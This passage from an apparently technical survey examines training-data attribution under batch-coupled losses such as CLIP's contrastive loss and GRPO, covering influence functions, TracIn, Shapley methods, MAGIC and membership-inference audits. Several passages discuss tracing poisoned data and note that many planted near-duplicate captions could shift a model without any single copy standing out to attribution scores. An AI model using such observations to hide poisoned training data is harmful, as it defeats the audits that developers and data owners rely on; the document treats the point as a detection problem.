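| Ranking, Delicious | 0.906 | 0.999 | 236 times |
| Node embedding, Karate | 0.407 | 0.419 | 1.9 times |

(These figures come from the December 2024 preprint. The abstract of the 2025 conference version by Deng and colleagues likewise reports a speed-up of up to 1,000 times.)

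VIF is about as accurate as retraining for Cox regression but less accurate for ranking, where the removed records were items in lists and the models were trained with ListMLE. Its estimates had correlations of 0.823 and 0.906 with the true effects on the two ranking datasets, and the lower correlation accounts for about 68% of the variation in those effects. Two retrainings agreed almost perfectly on both datasets, so the shortfall is VIF's error. The paper's summary therefore overstates the results when it describes VIF as matching retraining in every setting.

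The Karate test is the only one with a contrastive loss. It learns an embedding for each member of a karate club from random walks on the club's small friendship network. The walks differ from run to run, so even two retrainings correlated with each other at only 0.419.

Two noisy measurements agree with each other less than either agrees with the truth, so the 0.419 correlation between two retrainings understates how well a perfect estimate would do. If the noise in the two retrainings is independent, a perfect estimate of the average effect would correlate with a single retraining at √0.419, or about 0.65. Dividing VIF's 0.407 by that number puts its correlation with the average effect at about 0.63. Its scores are therefore informative but far from exact, though some of the error may come from random walks in VIF's calculation. The highest scores were at least plausible, since they went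 to well-connected members on the shortest path between the two people tested.

These models are all small, since the Cox and ranking models are linear and the embedding model has two layers. VIF's derivation also assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, but a deep network's loss is not convex. Deng and colleagues suggest that the approximations others use to apply classical influence functions to large networks could be adapted to VIF.

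### Separating the two roles of a contrastive pair

*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (preprint 2025, ICLR 2026) introduced the Extended Influence Function for Contrastive Loss (ECIF), a method for models like CLIP. ECIF computes two influences for each pair, one as a positive and one as a negative.

The positive influence is the classical one, with a weight on the two loss terms in which the pair is the positive.

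For the negative influence, ECIF gradually fades the pair out of the other terms' denominators by adding log ζ to every similarity in the pair's row and column of the similarity table. After the exponential, this multiplies the pair's entries by ζ. Nothing changes when ζ is 1, and the pair disappears from the denominators as ζ approaches 0. With similarities already divided by the temperature, the loss for another anchor k becomes

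Lₖ(ζ) = −sₖₖ + log( Σⱼ exp(sₖⱼ) + (ζ − 1) exp(sₖₙ) )

where n is the pair being removed. The rate of change at ζ = 1 is

dLₖ/dζ = exp(sₖₙ) / Σⱼ exp(sₖⱼ) = pₖₙ

This is the removed item's softmax weight in anchor k's row. To a first approximation, deleting a negative lowers the loss of every other anchor by the negative's weight in that anchor's row. The negative influence is H⁻¹ times the gradient of the sum of these weights, and adding the positive influence gives an estimate for deleting the whole record. In the dog photograph's row, the puppy caption has a weight of 0.119 and the soup caption 0.0008, so most of the effect comes from the puppy caption, the hard negative.

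The preprint gives the reciprocal of this share, 1/pₖₙ, in its main text, proof and algorithm. The conference presentation mentions the negative term without writing it out. The difference affects the experiments only if they used the printed formula. The gradient of 1/p points in the opposite direction from the gradient of p and is largest for easy negatives. With the printed formula, the soup caption's similarity in the dog's row would count 168 times as much as the puppy caption's, when it should count about 1/130 as much.

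#### Where the first-order estimate falls short

VIF's subtraction gives a different result for the same deletion. Removing a negative that makes up a share p of an anchor's denominator leaves 1 − p of it, so the anchor's loss falls by −log(1 − p). The table below compares this exact change, at fixed parameters, with the first-order estimate.

| Share of the removed negative | Exact fall in the other anchor's loss | First-order estimate | How many times too small the estimated gradient is |
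|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| 0.119 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 20 |

The first-order estimate is good for easy negatives but poor for very hard ones, which are the ones ECIF was meant to capture. A very hard negative can have a large share of the weight at the low temperatures common in practice, as in the earlier comparison, where one of two captions had 95%.

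This also suggests why VIF's guarantee for Cox regression may not extend to contrastive losses. In a large medical study, each patient is a tiny share of most groups at risk, so the whole step and the infinitesimal one give nearly the same result. In a contrastive loss, however, a hard negative can account for a large share of a row no matter how large the dataset is.

Adding up the separate effects of similar records can also underestimate their joint effect. Suppose two nearly identical captions each hold 45% of an anchor's row. Deleting either one lowers the anchor's loss by 0.60, which gives a sum of 1.20, but deleting both lowers it by 2.30. This error cannot arise at fixed parameters when the loss is a plain sum over examples, because the loss terms of a group then add up exactly. Someone who suspects a handful of planted near-duplicates would therefore do better to score them as a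 group, which VIF allows by setting several entries of the presence vector to 0 at once.

The preprint also derives an upper bound on the difference between ECIF's estimate and the result of retraining, assuming a convex loss. The bound is too loose to be strong evidence of accuracy, because it includes both the largest change that ECIF could have predicted and the largest change from a more exact calculation. A method that always predicted no change would also satisfy it.

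### What the tests on CLIP show

The ECIF experiments used a CLIP model fine-tuned on small labelled image sets with LoRA, which trains a few small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In the main test, the researchers removed 10% of the training data, chosen either at random or because ECIF scored it as most valuable or most harmful. They then compared a retrained model with one edited using ECIF's estimate. In every case, the edited model's accuracy was within half a percentage point of the retrained model's.

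That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the choice of data made little difference to the retrained models.

| Data removed before retraining | Aircraft photographs | Food101 | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 23.07% | 84.93% | 68.16% |
| Most valuable 10% | 22.93% | 84.80% | 68.23% |
| Most harmful 10% | 23.50% | 84.83% | 68.00% |

On Food101, removing "valuable" data lowered accuracy by 0.13 points more than removing random data, and results varied by about that much between repeats. On Flowers102, accuracy was slightly higher without the "valuable" data than without the "harmful" data. A method could pass this test while estimating individual effects badly, and an unedited model might well have passed.

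Other tests give ECIF's rankings more support. On Food101, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 84.1% as the researchers removed more of the data ECIF scored as valuable, up to 30%, while removing 30% at random raised accuracy. The clearest result came from a set of animal photographs in which people had mislabelled about 6% of the images by confusing similar species. For removals of less than 40% of the data, removing what ECIF scored as harmful gave over 10% higher accuracy than removing data at random. On Food101, ECIF also identified harmful data much better, and valuable data slightly better, than CLIPScore, which rates how well a caption fits an image without considering the model under study.

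It is unclear how much faster ECIF is than retraining. For Food101, the preprint's table lists 291.8 seconds for retraining and 29.12 seconds for ECIF. The preprint's text gives the same numbers in minutes and reports a 40–50% saving, although the numbers imply 90%. The conference presentation lists 875.4 and 436.8 seconds, with unchanged accuracy figures. These times are exactly 3 and 15 times the earlier ones, which suggests that someone rescaled the original measurements instead of repeating them. The safer reading is that ECIF is twice as fast as retraining.

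#### Finding mislabelled pairs

In another test, the researchers gave 10% to 30% of the training images wrong labels. The eight pairs that ECIF ranked as most harmful were all mislabelled. If 20% of the labels are wrong, eight pairs picked at random would all be mislabelled about once in 390,000 attempts, so the scores do respond to bad labels.

This adds evidence that ECIF can help clean a dataset, which is easier than predicting the effect of a deletion. A list of eight pairs does not show how many mislabelled pairs rank too low to notice. A mismatched pair also has a high loss of its own, so the positive influence alone might have been enough to find these pairs. Repeating the test without the negative influence would show whether this new term contributes anything.

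ECIF can also trace a particular mistake back to training data. Even irrelevant pairs can score highly for every mistake if they change the parameters a lot. The tracing score therefore limits the size of the parameter change and measures how much each pair can affect the mistake within that limit. The highest-scoring pairs resembled the misclassified images in shape or texture. A high score does not mean that deleting the pair would correct the mistake, because the score lets the pair's two roles take different weights, while deletion removes both roles completely.

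All of these scores depend on how the data are batched, since a pair serves as a negative only for other pairs in the same batch. ECIF's algorithm divides the dataset into new random batches, which may differ from those used in training.

### Scoring images without their negatives

Harilal, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *Where Did Your Model Learn That?*, took a simpler approach for image models that learn without labels. Their Influence-SSL score measures an image's influence on its own representation. It uses d, the distance between the embedding of an image and the embedding of a copy with added noise:

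score = −∇d · H⁻¹ ∇d

No other image appears in d, so the score does not account for the coupling directly. Negatives can affect the score only through the trained parameters and the curvature. Harilal and colleagues write the training loss as a sum with one term per image. This is inaccurate for SimCLR, one of the three methods they tested, because each SimCLR term also depends on the other images in the batch.

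In their analysis of a simple linear model, the score reduces to −2ε²|Wδ|², where ε is the size of the added noise, δ is its direction, and W is the matrix that turns images into embeddings. This is −2 times the squared distance that the noise moves the embedding. In this setting, adding the noise and measuring how far the embedding moves would give the same ranking without calculating any influence.

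The scores are highly reproducible. Across two training runs from different starting points, they correlated above 0.96 for SimCLR and for BYOL and Barlow Twins, which use no explicit negatives. They also help find duplicates. Among the car photographs in CIFAR-10, the five with the lowest BYOL scores were all copies of the same picture. A low score makes sense for a duplicate, since removing one copy leaves the others. But reproducible scores do not necessarily predict what happens when someone removes an image and retrains, and scores that leave out negatives cannot capture how an image affected the others in its batch.

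### Objections to influence functions in deep networks

VIF and ECIF also share the general difficulties of influence functions. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the classical formula assumes a true minimum with upward curvature in every direction. In deep networks, the loss is often flat or curved downward in some directions, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so H may have no inverse.

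*Distributional Training Data Attribution* calls it a misconception that influence functions need a convex loss. They work for a loss with many minima, provided that the model has reached a strict one, meaning that the loss rises in every direction from it. The formula then predicts how that minimum would move, but retraining from scratch could end in a different one.

Contrastive models often fail even this weaker condition. Applying the same rotation to every embedding changes no similarity, so the loss stays the same. If the last layers of the image and text networks can carry out such a rotation, the minimum is never strict. This flatness is fairly harmless, because the rotation doesn't change any test result that depends only on similarities, and the calculation can ignore those directions. Flat directions that change the model's behaviour are a bigger problem.

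A common remedy is to add a small positive constant to the curvature in every direction. In ECIF, this constant comes from a penalty on large parameters. A large enough constant makes the curvature matrix invertible, but it also shrinks the estimate most in the flattest directions, where a deletion could have moved the parameters furthest.

Research on ordinary losses has also questioned whether influence functions measure the effect of retraining. Harilal and colleagues cite findings that in neural networks the estimates can differ greatly from the results of leave-one-out retraining. The estimates may instead track how the existing model changes when it is adjusted to a changed loss, with a penalty for moving far from its current parameters and predictions. Such a measure could still help someone repair a model, but it would not show how the model would have turned out if trained without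 the record.

Even if the estimated change in parameters is right, the second half of the calculation can fail, because it multiplies that change by the gradient of the test loss and so assumes that the loss is linear in the parameters. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) attributes the errors it studies mainly to this step. If the validation loss curves sharply around the trained parameters, the linear approximation quickly becomes inaccurate as the parameters change. The paper proposes a version of the formula for models at a flat minimum of the validation loss. Replacing ℓᵢ with VIF's difference between two losses would not remove this error, since the test loss enters both formulas in the same way.

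In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues avoid inverting H. They sample many sets of parameters near the trained model and estimate influence from how losses vary across these sets. Their method scales to networks with billions of parameters, and they report state-of-the-art results at predicting the outcome of retraining.

A short derivation suggests how sampling could also handle a coupled loss. If the samples favour parameters in proportion to exp(−L), raising the weight of example i changes the average of a test result f by −Cov(f, ℓᵢ), the negative of the covariance between the two. For a coupled loss, ℓᵢ gives way to the difference that VIF uses, and the estimated effect of deleting record i is

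Cov( f, L(θ, all records) − L(θ, all records except i) )

This estimate requires neither an inverse nor a strict minimum. It is still first-order, so it may be inaccurate for a record whose removal changes the loss substantially.

Poisoned examples are hard to trace even when each example has its own loss term. *Delta-Influence* reports that two leading methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, often fail to trace a poisoned model's abnormal behaviour to the examples responsible. EK-FAC approximates the curvature one layer at a time, and TRAK compresses the gradients before comparing them. A defender who applied either method to a contrastive model by weighting only each pair's own term would face the same difficulties and would also miss the pair's effect as a negative in other pairs' terms.

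## Attribution that follows the training run step by step

Influence functions start from the finished model. Another family of methods goes back through the training run and credits examples at the updates that used them. These methods suit coupled losses in one respect, because they can use the actual batch behind each update. But most of them still assume that each example in the batch has its own gradient.

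### Splitting each update among its examples

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which tracks how much the loss on a test example falls at each update. If every update used a single training example, we could attribute the whole fall at that update to that example, and these attributions would add up exactly to the total fall in the test example's loss over training.

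Real updates use a batch, and Pruthi and colleagues concede that there is "no obvious way" to divide the change in loss among its members. They turn to an approximation. For a small step, the fall in test loss is about the learning rate η times the dot product of the test gradient and the batch gradient, which is large when the two point the same way. Under an ordinary loss, the batch gradient is an average of per-example gradients, so in a batch of b examples, example z gets

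(η/b) × ∇ℓ(test) · ∇ℓ(z)

TracIn adds this up over all the updates that used z. On a digit classifier, the approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss at each step. A version that needs less compute uses only saved copies of the model. In a CIFAR-10 test with 10% of the labels wrong, the top fifth of its ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, while influence functions found fewer than half.

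On a contrastive loss, the score depends on how the software computes ∇ℓ(z). If it runs each pair through the model by itself, the pair has no negatives and every score is zero. If it keeps the rest of the batch and differentiates only the pair's own term, the score leaves out the pair's effect as a negative in other pairs' terms.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a total among players by averaging what each one adds when they join in random order. Here the players are the examples in a batch, and a subset's value is the change in validation loss if the update had used only that subset's gradients. To first order in the learning rate, an example adds the same amount whichever examples joined before it, so its Shapley value equals its TracIn score. A second-order version includes interactions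 through curvature. On the language model GPT-2, the relative error in a subset's value was generally under 10% for the first-order version and under 4% for the second-order version.

Under a coupled loss, "using only a subset" could mean adding up some of the gradients from the full batch or recomputing the loss on the subset alone. Only recomputing removes a record's effect as a negative. But then an example's contribution depends, even to first order, on which examples are already in the subset, so the simple formula no longer holds. An exact calculation for a batch of 32 would cover more than four billion subsets, so in practice one would have to sample random orders in which to add the examples.

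The shortcut that makes In-Run Data Shapley nearly as fast as ordinary training would produce yet another set of attributions. It computes gradient products from the signals that backpropagation already sends through each example's activations. Under a contrastive loss, those signals come from every row in which the example appears. The resulting shares would add up to the batch gradient. They would include the push on a caption as a negative, but not how the caption's presence weakens or strengthens the pushes on other captions.

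### Following an example to the end of the run

Later training can undo or amplify what an example did to the model. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out takes this into account by removing an example from one update and replaying all the later updates with the same batches. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, approximate the resulting change in test loss as

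η ∇f · (I − ηH_last) … (I − ηH_next) g

where g is the example's gradient at the update that used it, I is the identity matrix, ∇f is the test gradient at the end of training, and each H is the curvature of a later batch's loss. (The learning rate can differ between steps.) Each factor shrinks the effect in directions where that batch's loss curves upwards, provided the step is not too large.

A document about quantum computing seen early in training has less influence on the final model if later batches contain more documents on the subject. Influence also varies with the stage of training. In a language model with 410 million parameters, it was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose again. Choosing better data only during the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of choosing it throughout.

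For a coupled loss, g should be the gradient of the batch loss with the example included, minus the gradient without it. The curvature terms can stay, since any batch loss has a curvature. The fast version of the method would still need to change, because it builds that curvature from per-example gradients.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, reduce the cost with a method called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one, so it needs only a handful of saved models. Over K steps, in a direction with curvature σ, SOURCE multiplies the example's average gradient by

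(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

(The full formula also divides by the size of the dataset.) In steep directions this is close to 1/σ, as in an influence function. In flat directions it approaches ηK, whereas 1/σ grows without limit. SOURCE can therefore handle models that have not finished training and models trained in several stages. In tests on regression, image classification and text classification, it predicted the effect of retraining without groups of examples better than earlier methods.

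SOURCE averages over the batches that training might have drawn, so it does not require a record of when an example was used. This is convenient under an ordinary loss, where the example's gradient at given parameters is the same in any batch. Under a coupled loss, a user would also have to average over the other examples that might share its batch, by sampling batches that contain it at each saved model.

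### Differentiating through the whole run

A metagradient is the derivative of a trained model's behaviour with respect to a choice made before training, such as how much weight to give each example. The obvious way to calculate one is to backpropagate through every training step, which requires storing the model at each step. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) stores the model at only a few steps and recreates the other states by replaying parts of the run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses this method to calculate exact influences for a single run with a fixed starting point and batch order.

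The calculation gives the derivatives for all the example weights together, without a separate gradient for each example. One calculation predicts how removing any subset of the data would change the loss on one test example, and it takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets and retrained an image classifier, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. The predictions were less accurate when they removed more data, because the method extrapolates from an infinitesimal change.

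*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports lower correlations for the same kind of image classifier, 0.91 for 1% removals and 0.78 for 5%, but over 0.99 for both with a fine-tuned language model. The paper also tries to save computation by measuring combinations of test examples. With 50 calculations for 500 test images, its best method lost most of the accuracy, reaching a correlation of 0.34 for 1% removals. *GUILD* (2026) applies *MAGIC*'s approach to robotics-style learning from demonstrations, scoring each demonstration as a whole.

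Like the classical influence function, MAGIC weights only an example's own loss term, so on CLIP's loss it would miss a pair's role as a negative. Engstrom and colleagues point out in an appendix that this simple weighting is incorrect for CLIP, and they correct it. With similarities already divided by the temperature, their loss for the photograph rows is

L = −Σᵢ wᵢ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / ( exp(sᵢᵢ) + Σⱼ wⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) )

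where the inner sum covers the other pairs. The weight wⱼ is 1 for a pair in the batch and 0 for one outside it. It now appears both in front of the pair's own term and in the other rows' denominators, so setting it to 0 removes the pair completely.

They used this loss to choose training data for a CLIP model, trained with a batch size of 4,096, from a pool of 12.8 million web pairs, about a fifth of which had disappeared from the web. The improvement over randomly chosen data was about twice that of the previous best method. This is good evidence that the scores help select data, but it does not test whether they predict the effect of deleting a given pair and retraining. Each calculation also added the weights at only one late step, number 2,800 of 3,125, so a pair's score depended on the other pairs it would have been batched with at that step.

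Giving a pair a weight of 2 also differs from putting two copies of it in one batch. In the weighted loss, a perfectly matched pair with no close competitors has a loss near zero at any weight. With two real copies, each photograph has two equally good captions, one of which counts as wrong, so the loss for its row cannot fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. Engstrom and colleagues noticed that duplicates in a batch caused problems with the contrastive loss, and changed their sampling to spread the duplicates out.

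| Method | Needs separable per-example gradients | What it credits on a contrastive loss if used unchanged | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Yes | The pair's own row, or nothing if run one pair at a time | Image classifiers |
| In-Run Data Shapley | Yes, but does not store them | Gradient passing through the pair's own activations | A language model |
| Fast trajectory-specific leave-one-out | Yes | The pair's own row, followed to the end of training | A language model |
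| SOURCE | Yes, at a few saved models | The pair's own row, averaged over a segment | Regression and classifiers |
| MAGIC | No | The pair's own row, followed exactly | An image classifier and language models |
| Metagradients with the corrected weights | No | Both roles, for a small change in weight | CLIP, by selecting data |

(The third column is a deduction from each method's formula. For the fast leave-one-out method and SOURCE, it assumes that the user supplies the gradient of the pair's own row.)

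### Dividing the credit for one update

An example's contribution to one update can be defined as the gradient of its own row, the batch gradient with the example minus the batch gradient without it, the effect of swapping it for a random example, or its Shapley share. Under an ordinary loss with a fixed divisor, all four give the same ranking to first order. The swap subtracts the average example's score from each score, and the other three definitions are identical.

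Under a coupled loss, the effect of two examples together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose an anchor has a positive and two duplicate negatives, all with the same score. The positive then has a third of the total, so the anchor's loss is ln 3, or 1.099. With one negative the loss would be ln 2, or 0.693, and with none it would be 0. Removing either duplicate alone therefore lowers the loss by about 0.41, while removing both lowers it by 1.099.

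Removing either duplicate lowers the loss by only 0.405, because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore credits the pair with 0.811, which is 0.288 less than their combined effect on the loss. Under the Shapley rule, whichever duplicate joins first adds 0.693 and the second adds 0.405, so each gets the average, 0.549. Own-row credit gives the duplicates nothing, because this row belongs to the anchor.

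| Rule | Credit per duplicate for the anchor's loss | Both duplicates | Credit per duplicate for the pull on the positive | Both duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap for a random caption | 0.203 | 0.405 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Small change in weight | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.405 | 0.811 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Shapley | 0.549 | 1.099 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

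(The pull omits the factor 1/τ. The swap assumes that half of all possible replacements are as hard as the duplicate and half have no effect.)

The Shapley figures depend on which training records count as players. These figures hold the anchor fixed, though it is a training record too. If the anchor is instead added in random order along with the duplicates, it gets 0.597 and each duplicate gets 0.251, which is less than its leave-one-out value. Anyone who pays data owners by Shapley value would first have to decide whether to count the anchor as a player.

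The problem gets worse with more copies. A hundred duplicates raise the anchor's loss by ln 101, or 4.6, but removing one of them lowers it by only 0.01. The hundred leave-one-out scores sum to just under 1, and no number of copies can push the sum above 1. Shapley credits sum to the full 4.6, but each copy gets only 0.046. Someone who planted a hundred copies of a caption could therefore have a large effect on the anchor without any single copy standing out under either rule.

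For contrastive losses, one-step leave-one-out is cheaper than it looks. Choose a direction for the parameters to move in, such as the test gradient, and let ṡᵢⱼ be the rate at which each similarity changes in that direction. A single extra pass through the network gives all of these rates. If mᵢ is the average rate in row i, weighted by the softmax weights, then pair n's presence changes the slope of row i's loss by

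pᵢₙ(ṡᵢₙ − mᵢ) / (1 − pᵢₙ)

Pair n's credit for all the rows with a photograph as the anchor is the sum of this quantity over the other rows, plus the slope of pair n's own row. The columns work the same way. No second batch gradient is needed. This is a derivation, and it fails if batch normalisation also links the examples. Leaving out the division by 1 − pᵢₙ gives the credit for a small change in weight.

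If the trainer fills every batch to a fixed size, another record takes the deleted one's place, so the swap describes deletion better than leave-one-out does.

### Averaging over the batches that might have been drawn

Deleting a record can also change the rest of the run, depending on how the trainer handles the batches. The trainer could keep every batch as it was, with a gap where the record used to be, or reshuffle the smaller dataset, which may change every batch even with the same random seed. Under a coupled loss, changing the batches also changes which records are compared with each other.

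MAGIC keeps the batches unchanged and sets the deleted example's weight to zero. Chen and colleagues retrained the same way to check their predictions. If a deleted image still passes through a network with batch normalisation, it still affects the other images in its batch, so this kind of test can confirm the derivative without testing true deletion.

The alternative is to consider all the models that training could have produced. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* defines an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of training results with and without it. This difference can be measured as a change in the mean or variance, or as the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. To estimate it, one trains several models with different starting points and batches, differentiates through each run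 to predict how that model would change without the example, and compares the predicted results with the original ones.

These measures can pick out different examples. In a small regression problem, removing one training point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. The paper's other tests used data on concrete and handwritten digits, all with ordinary losses.

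Variance may matter even more under a coupled loss. In a run like Carlini and Terzis's, two given pairs rarely share a batch, so a planted caption that only had an effect when batched with one particular photograph would do nothing in about 99 runs out of 100. Its average influence would be a hundredth of its effect in the remaining run. Someone who suspected that combination could deliberately put the two in the same batch, measure the effect, and multiply it by the probability that they would share a batch by chance.

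Without such a suspicion, averaging takes a lot of computation. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* argues that leave-one-out is noisy rather than broken, because removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution. If the removal shifts the average result by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, measuring that shift at twice its standard error takes about 800 independent runs with the example and 800 without it. Using the same starting point and batches in each pair of runs can reduce the number, because much of the noise cancels. For each test example, averaging MAGIC over 20 seeds would take 60 to 100 times the computation of one training run.

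### Crediting whole groups

Scoring the two duplicates in the worked example as a group credits them with the full 1.099. In *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) divide a dataset into k groups and estimate the effect of leaving out each one. Doing this by retraining takes k + 1 models, instead of n + 1 for a dataset of n records. They also adapted influence functions, TracIn and TRAK to groups, which made them up to 10 to 50 times faster but somewhat less accurate.

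Ley and colleagues add that the effects of single records may be too small to be meaningful. Differential privacy is designed to limit these effects, so stronger privacy leaves less for leave-one-out to measure.

Their speed-up comes from calculating one gradient for a whole group, which under an ordinary loss is the sum of its members' gradients. With contrastive training code, the same calculation would run without an error, but it would compare the group's members with one another even though they may never have shared a batch. The result would therefore measure something that did not happen in training.

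Grouping records by their actual training batches avoids the difficulty. The total loss at any given parameters is then a sum with one term per batch, so TracIn or MAGIC can score each batch as if it were a single example. This doesn't work with a memory queue, which links batches. Each score covers thousands of records, so it can narrow a search but cannot identify the record responsible.

### Attribution in reinforcement learning

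Reinforcement learning complicates attribution further because the model generates its own training data. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that training on a record changes the model, which then generates different records. Existing methods cannot trace a record's influence through these later records, partly because one cannot differentiate through random sampling. Hu, Wu and colleagues therefore apply TracIn within a single round of data collection and training.

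They studied PPO, which does not compare completions within a group, so each record has its own gradient once its advantage is fixed. In a small grid game, the most harmful records tended to have badly wrong advantages, often with the wrong sign. Dropping harmful records in each round sped up training and improved the final results, both in games and in training a language model on human feedback. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also filters a language model's own answers by approximate attribution during PPO and reports more efficient training.

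GRPO compares completions only within each prompt's group, so each prompt has its own gradient. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use this to select prompts in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*. They calculate a prompt's gradient from a group of answers, with the advantages normalised within the group, and measure how closely its direction matches that of the gradient for a set of validation problems. Training then proceeds in stages, each using the 10% of prompts that score highest for the current model.

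Generating new answers for every prompt would be slow. In one set-up, each step took 320 seconds for generation and 36 seconds for the gradient calculation. Zhu and colleagues therefore reuse answers that the original model wrote before training. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, their method averaged 69.5% on two target mathematics benchmarks after 500 steps. Training on all the prompts took 1,000 steps to reach about the same average, 69.4%. After 1,000 steps, their method averaged 70.3%.

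Part of this gain could come from avoiding prompts whose stored answers are all right or all wrong, from which the model learns nothing. But two simpler methods, which select prompts by pass rate and by "learnability", reached only 69.3% and 69.1% after 1,000 steps, so selecting by influence seems to help in other ways too. A drawback of reusing old answers is that a prompt the original model always failed has no gradient to score, even if the current model solves it half the time.

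Of the step-by-step methods described here, only this one and the corrected CLIP weights were tested on a coupled loss, and both tests measured the benefit of selecting data. Deng and colleagues did compare predictions with retraining on coupled losses, but their influence function starts from the finished model.

The problem of duplicate negatives returns when we assign credit to a single completion. In a GRPO group with one correct answer (reward 1) and two wrong ones (reward 0), the correct answer's advantage is √2, or 1.41. With only one wrong answer it would be 1, and with none the group would produce no gradient. Leave-one-out credits each wrong answer with 0.41 of that 1.41, and Shapley credits each with 0.71. A method that fixes the advantages before scoring the completions, as TracIn does for PPO, would give the wrong answers no credit for the correct answer's advantage.

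## Auditing which data shaped a model

An attribution score estimates what a training record changed. An auditor may also want to know whether the developer used the record, whether anyone can remove its effect, and whether the developer's account of the training data is true. Batch coupling complicates all three questions. A developer may have used a record only as a wrong answer for other records, which most tests for use do not cover. The record also changes the gradients of other records in its batch, and deleting its own loss term does not undo those changes. Even a truthful list of the training records is an incomplete account unless it also shows which records the loss compared with one another.

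### Was the record used?

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. With a classifier, the tester usually looks for unusually confident predictions. A contrastive image network outputs only an embedding. In *EncoderMI*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) found that four methods designed for classifiers were right 47% to 55% of the time on such networks, compared with 50% for guessing.

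EncoderMI tests whether an image was in the training set. Training on positive pairs should make the embeddings of altered copies of a training image more alike than those of a new image. The tester makes ten altered copies of the image and calculates the 45 similarities between their embeddings. To learn which similarities indicate membership, the tester trains a substitute model and compares the similarities for images in its training set with those for other images.

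On a MoCo model trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the best version of the test was right 91.4% of the time when the tester knew the training method, the network design and the kind of data, and 86.2% of the time when the tester knew none of these. The precision and recall in the first case imply that the test wrongly flagged about 10% of new images as training images. These conditions were favourable because the model had trained on each image 1,600 times and accuracy fell as the training set grew.

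Liu and colleagues also tried the method on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are secret. They collected images from Google and Flickr using common search terms to serve as likely members, and joined pairs of such images side by side to make images that were certain to be non-members. Accuracy was 66% to 75%, and the precision and recall imply that the test wrongly flagged 29% to 56% of the non-members as members. These results may still overstate the method's accuracy, because two random crops of a joined image can show different pictures, so their embeddings would differ more than usual for reasons unrelated to membership.

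An auditor checking whether a model trained on someone's photograph may not want to submit that person's face to it. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents UMID, a method that needs only the person's name and access to the model's weights. UMID adjusts an image of random noise to bring its embedding closer to the name's, and repeats this 100 times. If the model trained on that person's photograph, the results should match the name more closely, and be more similar to one another, than the results for gibberish names.

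UMID was right 90% to 95% of the time on CLIP models built on ResNet networks, but only 68% to 69% on a more modern design. In a test where 10% of the names were members, it found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the rest. Among 1,000 names, that means 90 correct flags and 29 false ones. If only 1% were members, the same rates would give 9 correct flags and 32 false ones. Cheng and colleagues trained all their models themselves, and consider audits of public models unreliable because nobody knows for certain which records are members.

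#### From suspicion to proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this uncertainty rules out membership inference as proof against a commercial model. Estimating a test's false positive rate requires knowing how the model would have behaved if it had not trained on the record, and outsiders cannot retrain it to find out. Using newer text as a comparison does not solve the problem, because it differs in other ways, such as the events it mentions. Unpublished drafts are not a safe comparison either, because publishing an article can influence other pages that the model trained on.

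Membership inference tests also often flag records that merely resemble a training record, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar records that the model memorised, but not which of them it trained on.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that data owners prepare for audits in advance. A newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article, and later rank that number against all the alternatives by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the article, the published number is no more likely to rank high than any other, so its chance of landing in the top k of M alternatives is at most k/M. With a billion alternatives, it would land in the top 1,000 by luck at most once in a million times.

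This argument does not depend on the loss function, so it also holds for batch-coupled losses. Under InfoNCE, however, the auditor must either score every alternative caption against the same negatives or score each one only by its similarity to the photograph.

*RepoMark* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models of code. The code's owner writes several equivalent versions of each file, publishes one, and later checks whether the model favours it, with a guaranteed limit on false detections. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) marks images with random colour stripes and reports that an earlier marking method had far more false positives than estimated.

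#### Records used as negatives

EncoderMI and UMID both measure how closely a model matches inputs that belong together, so neither tests for a record's effect as a negative. Under CLIP's loss, every record is also a positive, so they may still detect it. In dense retrieval, however, a passage mined as a hard negative may never be the right answer to any query, so this kind of audit could miss it.

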